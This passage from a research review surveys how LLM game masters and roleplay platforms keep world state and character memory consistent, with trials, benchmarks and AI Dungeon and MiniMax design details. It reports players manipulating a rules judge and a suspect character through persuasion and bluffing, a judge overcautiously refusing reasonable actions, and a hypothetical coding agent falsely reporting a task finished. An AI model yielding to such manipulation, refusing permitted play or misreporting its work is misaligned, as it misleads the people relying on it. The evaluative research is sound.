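The training data was built in the same way as the test, which gave the trained models an advantage over general-purpose models. Results on CroSS-MR, a separate benchmark that tests whether a model can identify a character's motive, are better evidence that the skill transfers. Training raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on it from 49.6% to 69.8%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 67.1%. This is the clearest example here of a design that improves how a model acts on memories rather than how it stores or finds them.

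### Stories that no player can change

BOOKMARKS, REVERIEMEM, PHASE-Tree and MemRole draw their memories from finished novels, scripts or games. In LongEvoRoleBench, if a model writes a bad line for Chandler, the next test still continues from the scriptwriters' line, so the mistake never enters his record. MemRole's test conversations develop freely for 20 turns, but its memories stay fixed, and MemRole leaves the learning of new memories during play to future work.

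In a live game, the model's own replies become part of the story's history. If persona drift makes Corrow polite for 16 episodes, the politeness could pass PHASE-Tree's thresholds and be made permanent as real character growth. A system that rereads the story would also find many scenes of Corrow being polite, which would seem to confirm the change.

Players also make claims. If Ilse says she paid for the key yesterday, the memory should record her claim, but it should record the payment only if it happened. A summary could easily merge the claim and the payment. A program that validates changes to the world could reject the payment if Ilse still has all her silver.

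## Game masters with an external world state, and their trials with players

Several research groups have built game masters that use a program to validate changes to the world, or have added other checks on what players can do. Some have also tested their systems with people.

### One turn at the cellar door

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes work in progress on a game master whose world is a collection of files in JSON, a text format for labelled data. Each file describes one thing, such as a town, a character or a quest. A town's file, for example, lists its entrances and its laws on carrying weapons. The model can propose changes to the files, but only a program can make them.

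Each turn has four steps, called Plan, Diff, Validate and Apply. Suppose the player writes that Ilse goes down to the cellar and steps inside.

1. **Plan.** The program gathers the relevant parts of the world, such as Ilse's location, the cellar door and anyone nearby. It gives them to the model along with the player's words.
2. **Diff.** The model interprets the words as a move and proposes one change: Ilse's location becomes the cellar.
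3. **Validate.** The program checks that the change has the right format, that the player may change this entry, and that the rules allow it. The door is locked, so the last check fails.
4. **Apply.** The program writes valid changes to the files and logs them. There are none this time, so Ilse stays where she is.

In the current version, the model writes the narration in the same call as the proposed change, before the program has checked the change. It may therefore describe the cold air and the smell of tar before the program rejects the move. Ideally, the model would narrate from the files after the Apply step and write that the door doesn't move, but this would take another model call.

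The log makes errors easier to trace. If the cellar door is unexpectedly open on turn 60, a designer can find the turn on which it opened and the change the program accepted.

### The turn as a decision process

Huang and colleagues describe the game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model someone acting in a world they can't fully see. When the player acts, the state of the world changes, and the player sees only part of the result. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and the action, but not on how the world got there. For example, a locked door stops Ilse whether Corrow locked it this morning or ten years ago.

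The formal version has six parts:

- *S* is the set of possible world states, meaning everything the files could contain.
- *A* is the set of actions. Each action is a pair (*k*, *x*), where *k* is a kind of action, such as "move" or "give", and *x* holds the details, such as the destination.
- *F* is the process that produces the next state, here the four steps above.
- *Ω* is the set of things the player might be shown.
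- *O* is the process that turns a state into narration.
- *ρ*₀ gives the probabilities of the possible starting states.

If the state is *s*ₜ and the player takes action *a*ₜ, one turn is

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), then *o*ₜ₊₁ ~ *O*(*s*ₜ₊₁)

where ~ means "drawn at random from". The conversation doesn't appear in the formula, so anything that matters later has to be in the files. If no file records that Corrow can't read, he may well read Ilse's note. Even a recorded fact can go missing, because the model receives only a selection of the files on each turn.

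The rule for applying changes has a gap too. If the model proposes changes *δ*₁, *δ*₂ and so on, the new state is

*s*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*s*ₜ, {*δ*ᵢ : Valid(*δ*ᵢ)})

which keeps every valid change and drops the rest. Suppose Ilse offers silver for the key, and a rule forbids Corrow to part with it. Taken literally, the formula would accept the loss of her silver and reject the transfer of the key. A designer would have to link the two changes so that they succeed or fail together.

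There is little evidence yet of how well the system works. About five people tested it informally over three months. Huang and colleagues picked 15 incidents from the records to illustrate the design. In one, something named earlier in the story came back sixteen turns later. Because the incidents were chosen as successes, they don't show how often the system fails. A pilot comparison with simpler versions covered at most three scenes, and the LLM judge's scores varied too much to be useful. The main player study, which will compare the system with ordinary chat over three 20-minute sessions each, is still being planned.

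### Other places to put the check

The table shows how four designs could handle a player who writes that Ilse smashes the cellar lock with a hammer.

| Design | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validated changes to files | The model proposes that the lock is broken, and the program checks this against the rules | No rule covers smashing locks |
| Fixed set of changes | The model picks "unblock a location", and the program opens the way | The model picks it when the player hasn't earned it |
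| Judge of player input | A second model decides whether the attempt is allowed before the game master sees it | The judge refuses a reasonable attempt |
| Graph of plot milestones | The system checks whether the story has reached the point where Ilse may enter | Every clever way in fails until she finds the letter |

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, tested a fixed set of changes to the world state. Their model can request only three: moving an item, unblocking a location and moving the player. A program checks each request and carries it out. Unlike in a classic text adventure, many actions can lead to the same change. In one of the two test scenarios, a girl has to get into a locked garden to fetch her turtle. Some players used the key and others broke the lock with a hammer. One climbed through a window that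 happened to be in the world description.

CriticaLLM, a game master by Berlaimont and colleagues, has a judge that reads each player input together with the room description and the game state, then passes the input on or rejects it with an explanation. The game master's prompt contains only a plot summary and the last three phases of play, so each map square can store notes about what happened there, such as a broken chest, which the program adds to the prompt when a player comes near. The judge screens only what players write, so the game master can still contradict the map.

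A graph of milestones keeps the story's events in order. Each milestone is an event, and each arrow between milestones carries a condition. For example, "Ilse learns who is in the cellar" would follow "Ilse finds the letter", and the system would hold back the harbourmaster's name until the condition was met, much like an ordering commitment in NCP-Bench. The graph wouldn't record who has the key or how much silver Ilse has left, so it would need to work alongside one of the other designs. In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) planned a tool of this general kind to enforce pivotal events in their game, ChatRPG.

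### Two versions of one game master

Jørgensen and colleagues had already built two versions of ChatRPG and compared them in trials with players. The static version sends GPT-4 a set of instructions and the whole conversation on every turn. The agentic version uses two agents. The Narrator calls functions that resolve battles, injuries and healing, then writes the reply. The Archivist reads the reply and records any new or changed characters and places.

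The Archivist updates the record after the Narrator writes the text, which is the reverse of the order in Orchestrated Reality. In one example, the Narrator wrote that a barracks door was locked, and the Archivist added this to the description of the barracks. A mistake in the Narrator's text could enter the record the same way, as with NCP-Bench's fact ledger.

Twelve players, eleven of them men, tried both versions, with the order balanced across the group. They explored, talked to a character and fought an enemy, then filled in a questionnaire. The table shows seven of the questionnaire's 14 measures, on a scale from −3 to 3.

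| Measure | Static | Agentic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery | 0.68 | 2.33 | 0.004 |
| Interesting story | 1.17 | 2.33 | 0.019 |
| Immersion | 1.64 | 2.42 | 0.034 |
| Coherent story | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.040 |
| Story adapted to the player | 1.42 | 2.27 | 0.175 |
| Autonomy | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0.194 |
| Engaging characters | 1.50 | 1.92 | 0.295 |

The agentic version had the higher average on all 14 measures, and Jørgensen and colleagues count nine of the differences as significant. With so many measures, though, a few differences could pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. None of the reported *p*-values is below about 0.0036, the stricter threshold obtained by dividing 0.05 by 14. These players still probably preferred the agentic version overall, because the differences were all in the same direction.

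It's less clear why they preferred it. Both versions store characters and their health outside the model, so the trial didn't compare a game with external state to one without it. The agentic version also had new instructions, worked examples and better combat. In the static version, one player tried to kick a ball and found that his character had tripped. Others liked that the agentic version pushed back more. Nobody counted contradictions in the transcripts, so the higher coherence rating may be due to any of these changes.

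### Nine experienced players

Berlaimont and colleagues gave CriticaLLM to nine volunteers with experience of tabletop roleplaying. Eight of them rated the story as coherent or fairly coherent. But six felt that their choices had little or no impact, and five felt that the game master mostly failed to understand what they were trying to do.

The researchers blame the short prompt, which leaves out older actions. They also see a conflict between keeping to the plot and adapting it to the players. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey covered only one version, so its results can't distinguish between them.

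All nine players had at least one input rejected. Six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate, and six found the checking system useful for immersion, but six also said the checks were easy or fairly easy to get around. In a separate test, the researchers tried 11 kinds of persuasion on the judge, from begging to citing an invented rulebook. These attempts usually failed, though they worked much more often on Llama 3.3 than on the smaller Gemma 2. The test used fixed prompts, so it didn't measure what happens when players keep rewording a request.

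### A suspect with a knowledge tree

In the largest of these trials, two versions of a detective game differed clearly in their transcripts but not in their ratings. Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, had 33 people interrogate Adrian Gale, the suspect in a missing-person case. Each person played both versions in random order, for 20 minutes each. Both versions ran on Llama 3.1 70B.

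The structured version stores the case as a tree of facts and lies. Each entry records whether the player has discovered it and which other entries it contradicts. When the player asks a question, one model call picks the most relevant entry that the player is allowed to unlock. A second call writes Gale's answer, and a third checks whether the answer conveyed the entry. If it did, the program shows the entry to the player on a board. The player advances the case by connecting two entries that contradict each other, and Gale can confess only after the fourth phase. The other version gives one model a long prompt, with no tree, board or phases.

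Rahmati and Zhao searched the transcripts for "critical hallucinations", meaning garbled output or invented claims that break the story or send the player after clues that don't exist. These appeared in 17.80% of replies from the single prompt and 6.27% of those from the structured version. The counts below were calculated from the percentages they report.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Structured version |
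|---|---|---|
| Invented alibi | 88 | 13 |
| Invented person, place or lead | 42 | 27 |
| Contradiction of the physical setting | 15 | 2 |
| Broken character or garbled output | 5 | 0 |
| Accepting a false claim by the player | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **152** | **49** |

Most of the improvement came from alibis, because the tree specified which lie Gale should tell and he no longer had to make one up. The tree helped less with people and places the author had never mentioned, and it may not have helped when players bluffed. In one session, a player claimed to be the kidnapped woman, and Gale answered as if this were true.

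With the single prompt, 10 of the 33 players also got the full confession that ends the game, after an average of 33.6 turns. One made up a GPS tracker, and another pretended to be Gale's lawyer and advised him to confess. Nobody got a confession from the structured version, but nobody completed its four phases either. Eleven players found three contradictions, the most anyone found, and nine found none. The result shows that the lock prevented a confession for 20 minutes, but it doesn't show that the game was well paced.

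Despite all this, the players rated the two versions about the same. None of the nine questionnaire items differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Gale's memory and the consistency of his personality got similar scores. So did his resistance to giving up the truth, even though almost a third of the players had made him confess in one version and none had in the other.

Players encountered an average of 4.6 critical hallucinations with the single prompt and 1.5 with the structured version. This threefold difference had no clear effect on how reliable the suspect seemed. With 33 players, the study could have missed a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

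In the structured version, Gale also had to reveal whatever entry the first model call picked, even if the question had barely touched on it. He might bring up the tunnels unprompted and act as though the detective had mentioned them first. Rahmati and Zhao classed abrupt revelations of true facts as pacing problems, not hallucinations, so the count left them out, but they were the most common complaint about broken behaviour in the survey. Players may have noticed fewer false alibis and more abrupt revelations, and the two could have cancelled out in the ratings.

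The versions also used different story details, to stop players carrying knowledge from one to the other. The board may also have led players to ask more ordinary questions, which would lower the error count without making the model more reliable. Testing the tree without the board would show how much each contributed.

### Do players miss the errors or forgive them?

Rahmati and Zhao used transcripts because they didn't expect players to recognise the errors. A player who hears that Gale stopped at a depot on the edge of town can't know that the author never wrote one. The player may still spend five minutes on a lead that goes nowhere and never learn why.

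In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025) also found similar ratings for two versions of a detective game, this one played by voice. Ten players questioned two suspects and reported to an interviewer, and GPT-4o ran all three characters. One version had detailed instructions on each character's traits, emotions and limits, while the other had only a general description of each role. Players spent about half an hour on each version without knowing how the two differed.

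None of the 28 questionnaire items showed a reliable difference between the detailed instructions and the loose ones. The averages were 4.28 and 4.07 out of 5, respectively. Players noticed delays, contradictions and confusing controls. Figueiredo and Elumeze conclude that people notice visible breakdowns but not hidden improvements to the prompt.

That conclusion needs evidence that the detailed instructions made the characters more consistent. The player study didn't count errors in the transcripts, so the two versions may have been equally consistent. The Gale study is stronger on this point because it measured a difference in errors that the ratings didn't reflect. Figueiredo and Elumeze also caution that a study with ten players could detect only large differences, and that similar scores don't prove the versions are equivalent.

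Other players noticed inconsistencies but enjoyed the game anyway. Before the ChatRPG comparison, eight people tried the static version in a pilot study. Many complained that details such as the number of enemies changed, and the game master sometimes forgot an item the player had just picked up. Still, all eight said they would play again. With CriticaLLM, eight of the nine players encountered strange behaviour and six saw narration that didn't match the map, but eight called the story coherent.

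Players therefore seem to miss some errors and forgive others. Whether they miss or forgive an error probably depends on the game. A wrong number of bandits spoils one fight, but a false alibi can make a mystery unsolvable. Session length should matter too. A player who has spent 20 minutes with a suspect has little to lose, but one who has spent months earning Corrow's trust would be more upset if he forgot it. None of these trials lasted long enough to test that.

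To help separate the two explanations, researchers could show players the contradictions from their transcripts after the session and ask whether they had noticed each one and whether it had bothered them.

### What still goes wrong

Góngora and colleagues checked every turn of their trial by hand, so their results show where a program does and doesn't help. Eight people played two scenarios each, half with Gemini 1.5 Flash and half with Llama 3 70B. All finished both, and the researchers recorded 38 errors. In 30 cases, the model proposed the wrong change or left out the right one. In the other eight, its proposal was sound but the system couldn't do what the player wanted.

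Fifteen of the errors had the same cause. The program stored the girl's pet as "Turtle", but the pet's description said she called it Hojita, so players did too. The model sometimes tried to move "Hojita", and the program rejected the request because no object had that name. The stored world stayed consistent, but the action failed even though the player had done nothing wrong.

The program can also accept a bad decision from the model if it has the right form. In one scenario, a cell opened only when the player solved a riddle. The model had the correct answer in its prompt, yet it accepted wrong answers from two players. The program then unblocked the cell, as the model requested, because unblocking a location was a permitted change. This resembles the false passes in CoC-Seduce. The program could instead compare the player's answer with the stored one, but then it might reject a correct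 answer phrased in an unexpected way.

Some events don't fit the stored world. One player tried to improvise an item that the scenario hadn't declared and was refused. Others wanted to walk to the kitchen and put the turtle down there, but the program couldn't handle that order because it always moved items before it moved the player. A stronger model would probably work out who Hojita is, but it can't change an order fixed in the code. Better models should therefore reduce the 30 errors much more than the eight.

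A correct state doesn't guarantee correct narration. Over 24 turns of Orchestrated Reality, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. No file recorded which hand, and the program didn't check the text. Adding a field for the hand would cover that detail but not another character's scar or limp, and the narrator could still contradict the field, as in D&D Agents. A second model could instead compare each draft with the files and earlier narration, much as ConWriter checks a scene before accepting it.

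Stricter checks can also make the game less enjoyable. CriticaLLM's judge refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. But the player only wanted to shoot, and the game's rules should determine whether an arrow can hurt a ghost. The judge also told a female character that a girl shouldn't explore the dungeon alone, but allowed a male character to do so. In the Gale study, some players who wanted to roleplay as a detective disliked looking away from the conversation to work on the board, and a few preferred the freedom of the single prompt.

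### Why the trials can't be ranked

The trials used different measures, so their results can't show which design gives players the best game. ChatRPG's coherence rating rose by 1.25 points on a scale from −3 to 3. CriticaLLM's players chose among four answers from "no" to "yes", and Gale's interrogators used five levels of agreement.

Rahmati and Zhao record an error if Gale invents a depot, but ChatRPG's Narrator is meant to invent such places, and the Archivist adds them to the world. We can therefore infer little about an open-ended adventure from an error rate measured in a mystery with one fixed solution.

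*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers about game characters and similar agents that use language models. The papers measured success with at least eight different instruments, including player questionnaires, task success rates and scores for overlap with reference texts. Sixteen had no baseline, so they couldn't show that a new design was better than an old one. User studies typically had about 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university. The trials of ChatRPG, CriticaLLM, and Figueiredo and Elumeze's game had fewer than half as many.

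Differences in speed can also distort ratings, because a design that keeps the world more consistent could still get lower ratings if it makes players wait. Only seven of the 42 papers reported numerical response times. Games that used GPT-4 or GPT-4o over the internet mostly took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond, and in the slowest game, 40% of participants named the delay as a problem. In CriticaLLM, the game master can't start until the judge has finished, and Gale needs two model calls in a row to answer.

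Repeating the trials with newer models would help, but 18 of the 42 papers released no materials, and only ten published their full prompts. Jørgensen and colleagues released the code for both versions of ChatRPG, and Góngora and colleagues released their code and game logs. Other researchers could run either game with a current model, change only how the game stores the world state, and count the errors as well as asking the players.

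## Records from commercial roleplay platforms

People use commercial roleplay platforms for months or years, far longer than any of the trials with players lasted. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of memory in AI companions, had conversations of up to about 1,000 turns. The companies that run these platforms can see how such conversations go but publish little about them. Two have published more than most. AI Dungeon's help pages explain what the model receives on each turn, and the Chinese company MiniMax has described what it learned from its roleplay apps, Talkie and Xingye.

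### How AI Dungeon fills the context

AI Dungeon limits the context on every turn because longer contexts cost more to process. The limit depends on the model and the player's subscription. According to AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*, the program first adds the required elements, which are the instructions to the model, essential plot facts, a story summary, a short style note, any text from scripts, and the player's latest action. They can fill up to 70% of the context. If they exceed that, the program cuts the story summary first.

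Three other kinds of text share the remaining space:

- **Story cards (about 25%)** are notes about people, places or ideas. A card enters the context only if one of its trigger words has come up recently.
- **History (about 50%)** is the story itself, starting from the latest turn and going back until the space runs out.
- **The memory bank (about 25%)** holds short summaries of older turns. An embedding model compares them with the player's latest action, and the most similar ones go in.

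Suppose Ilse's adventure at the harbour inn has reached turn 300, with a context of 8,000 tokens. If the required elements take 2,000, the program splits the other 6,000 into 1,500 for story cards, 3,000 for history and 1,500 for memories. At 150 tokens per turn and 100 per memory, the model receives the last 20 turns in full and 15 memories. The program searches the last 15 turns for trigger words, a number it gets by dividing the 1,500 tokens for story cards by 100.

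| Fact | Where it is stored | What the model receives on turn 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse is trained in picking locks | Essential plot facts | The fact, on every turn |
| The harbourmaster is hiding in the cellar | A story card with the trigger "cellar" | The card, if "cellar" came up in the last 15 turns |
| Ilse wedged a chair under the door handle on turn 292 | History | The original text |
| Ilse hid a rope in the stables on turn 120 | A memory | A short version, if the memory still exists and is among the 15 best matches |
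| Corrow held a bill upside down on turn 8 | A memory that says only that he and Ilse settled the bill | Nothing that shows he can't read |

The story card can fail even when its text is correct. If Ilse writes that she goes downstairs and tries the door, and nobody has mentioned the cellar recently, the card isn't added to the model's input, and the model may invent someone else behind the door.

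Triggers can also fire too often. AI Dungeon's *How do I manage my Context?* warns that a card for Emily with the trigger "Em" will also be triggered by "them" and "gems", because the program finds triggers inside other words. A card with the trigger "inn" would be triggered by "dinner" and "beginning", and could crowd out the card about the cellar.

The memory bank can lose a fact when a summary leaves it out or when the program deletes the whole memory. AI Dungeon's *All About the Memory System* describes one new memory for every six turns, starting on turn 12, so Ilse's adventure would have produced 49 by turn 300. AI Dungeon's *What is the Memory System?*, apparently an older version of the same text, gives one memory for every four turns. It also lists 25 memory slots for free players and 400 for the most expensive subscription. If those limits still apply, a free player would have lost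 24 of the 49 memories, starting with the least used. The rope matters only once, when Ilse goes back for it, so the memory of it would be an early candidate for deletion.

The newer version also describes a summary that updates every 15 turns and can replace the recent history it covers. Even a recent detail like the chair might then reach the model as a paraphrase. If a player corrects an old mistake in the story, the mistake can remain in the summary until the player corrects the summary too.

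Enlarging the context increases the space for history by a larger proportion, because the required elements don't have to grow with it. With 16,000 tokens, Ilse's history would get 7,000 instead of 3,000. In June 2026, AI Dungeon's owner, Latitude, announced that some models could offer up to twice the context, according to *How Caching and Optimized Context Works* (2026). These models cost less to run because they reuse calculations from earlier turns. Such reuse normally requires the beginning of the context to stay the same, but AI Dungeon's usual layout puts the changing story cards before the history. The new "Optimized Context" setting therefore probably arranges the text differently, and the shares in the example may not apply to it.

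AI Dungeon has no external state to correct the model. Latitude's other game, Voyage, stores health, inventory and quests in a game state, but the company left this out of AI Dungeon because it sees that game as collaborative storytelling. AI Dungeon's *Why does the AI forget or mix things up?* says that even information guaranteed to be in the context doesn't always work. It advises players to retry, reword the information or edit the reply. The help pages explain how facts get lost but don't measure how often, and players may hide many of the failures by repairing replies themselves.

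### What MiniMax learned from its users

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* draws on three years of work on the roleplay apps Talkie and Xingye. Until mid-2024, the company judged new models mainly by A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. It compared how long people kept using the app, how much time they spent in it and how many turns their conversations lasted. These tests often took a week or more.

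Loyal users also skewed the tests. When MiniMax replaced the model behind a familiar character, the change in style could feel like a change in the character, and some users complained on social media or switched back to the old version. A model the company considered better could therefore lose a test simply because it was different. MiniMax eventually built a way to run tests only on characters that were new to the user.

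For these users, a persona evidently includes habits of speech that its written description doesn't capture. If a designer moves Corrow to a new model and leaves his system prompt unchanged, a player who has known him for months may still find him unfamiliar.

MiniMax also reports a significant drop in conversation turns after turn 20. It concludes that novelty drives short conversations, while longer ones depend on a stable emotional connection. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures. People might also stop because the scene has ended or the model has started making mistakes. MiniMax later found that the number of turns was a weaker and noisier sign of satisfaction than session length.

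The points at which users regenerated replies may be more informative. These were mostly turning points, such as a confession of love. An average error rate gives these replies the same weight as any other, although one bad reply at such a moment may matter more to the user than several during small talk.

### Looking for faults in Role-Play Bench

MiniMax wrote Role-Play Bench to test models faster. It checks replies for clear faults instead of comparing them with an ideal answer. If Ilse asks Corrow whether he likes her, he could grunt, change the subject or tell her to pay her bill, and players would disagree about which is best. But most would agree that a warm declaration of friendship on turn 3 is wrong.

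The benchmark uses 100 characters in Chinese and 100 in English. For each one, a model plays both the character and the user in three 100-turn sessions. An LLM judge scores only the character's side. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights of the three dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 50% | Mixed languages, broken formatting, confused identities, contradictions, breaches of the setting's physical or magical laws |
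| Stories | 25% | Repeated phrases or events, a plot that stalls, sudden twists without a cause, breaks in character |
| User Preferences | 25% | Speaking for the user, ignoring the user, giving the user nothing to respond to, mishandling boundaries |

One common fault was confusion about who was who, often when a single model played several characters and a narrator. In MiniMax's example, a stoic man suddenly starts trash-talking like another character, a gamer. This confusion resembles the echoing that Luo and Laban found between two speakers.

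Models also failed to account for physical limits. Two characters would say goodbye and walk away from each other, then carry on talking at a normal volume. A fact ledger might miss this error because the earlier text doesn't state that they can't hear each other, but a program that stored each character's location could catch it.

After turn 20, most models wrote worse, repeated themselves and moved the plot forward less. Many also wrote longer and longer replies. According to MiniMax, these longer replies contained more logical gaps, which made the conversation even worse. As with long stories, though, they may have had more gaps only because they were longer. MiniMax trained its own roleplay model, MiniMax-M2-her, to keep its replies short, and reports that it stayed stable for all 100 turns.

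This decline and the drop in users' turns both come after turn 20, but the benchmark conversations involved no people, so they can't show why people leave. The judge reads 20 turns at a time, which makes it hard to tell exactly where the decline begins.

Self-play could exaggerate repetition, because a model that tends to repeat itself is talking to a copy with the same tendency, whereas a bored person might change the subject. MiniMax checked this by using one fixed model as the user for every character, and reports statistically similar results. But the fixed model may still be less likely than a person to change the subject when a conversation gets repetitive.

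### Does MiniMax's ranking hold up?

MiniMax-M2-her came first on Role-Play Bench, with 84.65 out of 100. Of the benchmark's three dimensions, it ranked first on Worlds and User Preferences and fifth on Stories. It would still lead if all three counted equally, with 86.0 to GPT-5.1's 82.0.

The choice of characters and faults is a more serious concern because it gives MiniMax-M2-her an advantage over general-purpose rivals. MiniMax took the benchmark's characters from its own library of more than a million prompts, and used the same library to generate the model's training conversations. During training, another model rewrote passages with contradictions, repetition or mixed languages, which are faults the benchmark penalises. Even if MiniMax kept the test characters out of training, the model was trained on very similar material.

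The model ranked lower on two other tests, CoSER and PALATE. CoSER uses conversations based on novels. PALATE, from *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated users trained on the roleplay conversations of five real people. The table shows the five models evaluated on all three tests. The scales differ, so only the models' order within each column can be compared across tests.

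| Model | Role-Play Bench | CoSER | PALATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2-her | 84.65 | 57.30 | 62.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.63 | 61.10 | 83.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.23 | 60.68 | 77.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.27 | 58.68 | 78.40 |
| CoSER-70B | 45.38 | 35.95 | 54.64 |

The other four models keep almost the same order in every column, while MiniMax-M2-her falls from first to fourth. In the complete PALATE results, it came 14th of 16. The model seems to benefit from being tested on its developer's own benchmark, Role-Play Bench, but the tests also measure different things. For example, GPT-4o, which has no connection with MiniMax, came seventh of 17 models on Role-Play Bench and 15th on CoSER.

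MiniMax-M2-her even shows different strengths on CoSER and Role-Play Bench. Stories was its lowest-ranked dimension on Role-Play Bench, but on CoSER the model ranked first of 17 models for storyline quality and only ninth for character fidelity.

Du and colleagues' results aren't independent, since several of the researchers work at MiniMax. Their Role-Play Bench scores for the leading models also exactly match MiniMax's own, so they probably didn't run those models again. PALATE is a more independent check, but its simulated users represent only five people. None of these rankings includes the strongest models of December 2026.

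MiniMax reports that Role-Play Bench correlates closely with how models perform on its apps, but it gives no figures that outsiders could check. In a related test, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt a scoring guide from MiniMax's published dimensions and used it to compare replies that a real user had rated differently in the same conversation. The guide ranked the replies in the same order as the user 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

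This doesn't refute MiniMax, because the researchers used their own judge and compared single replies, whereas MiniMax compares models over long conversations. Their own general guide also did no better than guessing, at 48.0%. A guide written for each user, which also took the user's next message into account, reached 61.3%. Counting faults may be a reasonable way to reject a bad model but a poor way to predict which of two acceptable replies a particular person will prefer.

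### Fault rates at another company

Li and Wu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, adapted MiniMax's three dimensions to test their own company's system. Five models played 50 characters in 100-turn conversations with simulated users. Of nearly 50,000 replies, 14.00% contained at least one fault. If faults were independent and equally likely on every turn, the chance of getting through 20 turns without one would be

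0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. The company's repair system cut the share of faulty replies to 4.94%, which would raise that chance to 36%.

The system first looks for the cause of each fault. For a forgotten event, the cause could be a failure to store it, retrieve it or use it. The system then edits the character's memory, the standing instructions or the rules for building each prompt. It keeps an edit only if the character does better in test scenes. It also revises its own rules for choosing repairs, but the experiment doesn't show how much this contributed.

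In 600 blind comparisons, people preferred the repaired version 294 times and the original 119 times, with 187 ties. People therefore tended to prefer conversations with fewer faults, even though fault-based scoring in PALATE predicted preferences between single replies badly. Li and Wu report only totals across all turns and models, so their results don't show whether faults became more common after turn 20.

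### Complaints about forgetting

Studies of users' complaints support parts of MiniMax's account. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched negative reviews of a chatbot to the version of the app each reviewer was using. Ratings varied between versions, and reviewers often compared a new version unfavourably with an earlier one. Recurring complaints included worse memory and worse conversation. But an update can also bring more adverts or stricter filters, so a drop in ratings isn't necessarily due to a new model.

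In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 22.22% of the discussions about models mentioned personality shifts within a supposedly stable version. These shifts could be persona drift, unannounced changes by the company or ordinary variation between replies. Members advised one another to keep diaries and copies of important conversations.

Forgetting also appears in the app store reviews that *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined. A user of the companion app Linky had to "remind it constantly", and a HiWaifu user complained that the app forgot the details of their persona.

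Reviews can't show how common forgetting is, because satisfied users may not write them. Counting complaints automatically adds more errors. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) sorts complaints by searching for terms such as "forgot", which would also match a review from a user who forgot a password.

Player complaints led Friends & Fables, an AI roleplaying platform, to change its memory design. It had replaced its memory for individual characters with a more general system, and players then reported that characters forgot earlier conversations after the player went off to do something else. According to its *Patch Notes 25.41* (2025), the company brought character memory back and now tags each memory with the characters who should have it. REVERIEMEM similarly lists who could know each fact.

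Better memory doesn't always improve a conversation, because a companion can recall a fact correctly and still spoil the moment by mentioning it. In *Before Bringing It Up*, one participant was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the participant had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another had started a new conversation to keep an old personal problem out of it.

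## Evidence from working agents outside games

Companies also use language models as agents that write software, answer customers and run small businesses, often for hours or days at a time. Ma and colleagues argue that these agents face the same task as a game master. If so, failures in games should help predict failures at work.

### A coding project as a game session

Suppose an agent is building a booking website for the harbour inn. Each part of an NCP-Bench session has a counterpart in the project.

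| In the game | In the coding project | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the ledger | The program stores prices in cents | A new page treats them as whole euros and charges guests 100 times too much |
| Commitment that something stays true | Card numbers never appear in the log | The agent adds a line that prints them while it looks for a bug |
| Commitment about order | Back up the bookings before changing the database | The agent changes the database first |
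| Commitment to reach a goal | Guests can cancel a booking | The agent says the project is finished, but the cancel button does nothing |
| Player input | The owner asks for a calendar view | The agent redesigns the menu instead |

The comparison is weaker for facts stored outside the conversation, such as the price format, which the agent can look up again in a file. But some conditions are never written to a file. If the owner mentions on the first day that the old invoices must stay as they are, only the conversation records it, and a coding agent can lose track of that remark just as a game master can lose track of Corrow's upside-down bill.

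### The assistant's persona in long coding sessions

Coding agents also have a persona, normally that of a careful, impersonal assistant. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this persona lasts through long sessions of real work. They collected 57 sessions from 29 donors. The one they studied most closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as opening a file or running a test.

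They copied the conversation at 12 points, asked each copy a question, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. The five main questions were about the model's relationship to code, such as its favourite programming language. A model typically answers that it has no preferences if it hasn't been through a coding session, but after one it might pick Python. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's manner).

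Any long text might change a model's answers, so Ding and colleagues also asked the questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The measure is

drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, so its drift was 0.83.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 drifted by at least 0.30. Drift ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, which sounded more like an assistant after the session, to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, which was tested at only one point. Reasoning models did no better or worse as a group. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

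A model can have low drift without having kept the persona. Claude Opus 4.1 had a drift of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its answers were far from the assistant's manner even without the coding session. The size of the measured drift also depends on the judge. Judges from five model families scored answers from across the 57 sessions and disagreed about whether the average drift was above or below zero, though they agreed more about which models drifted more than others.

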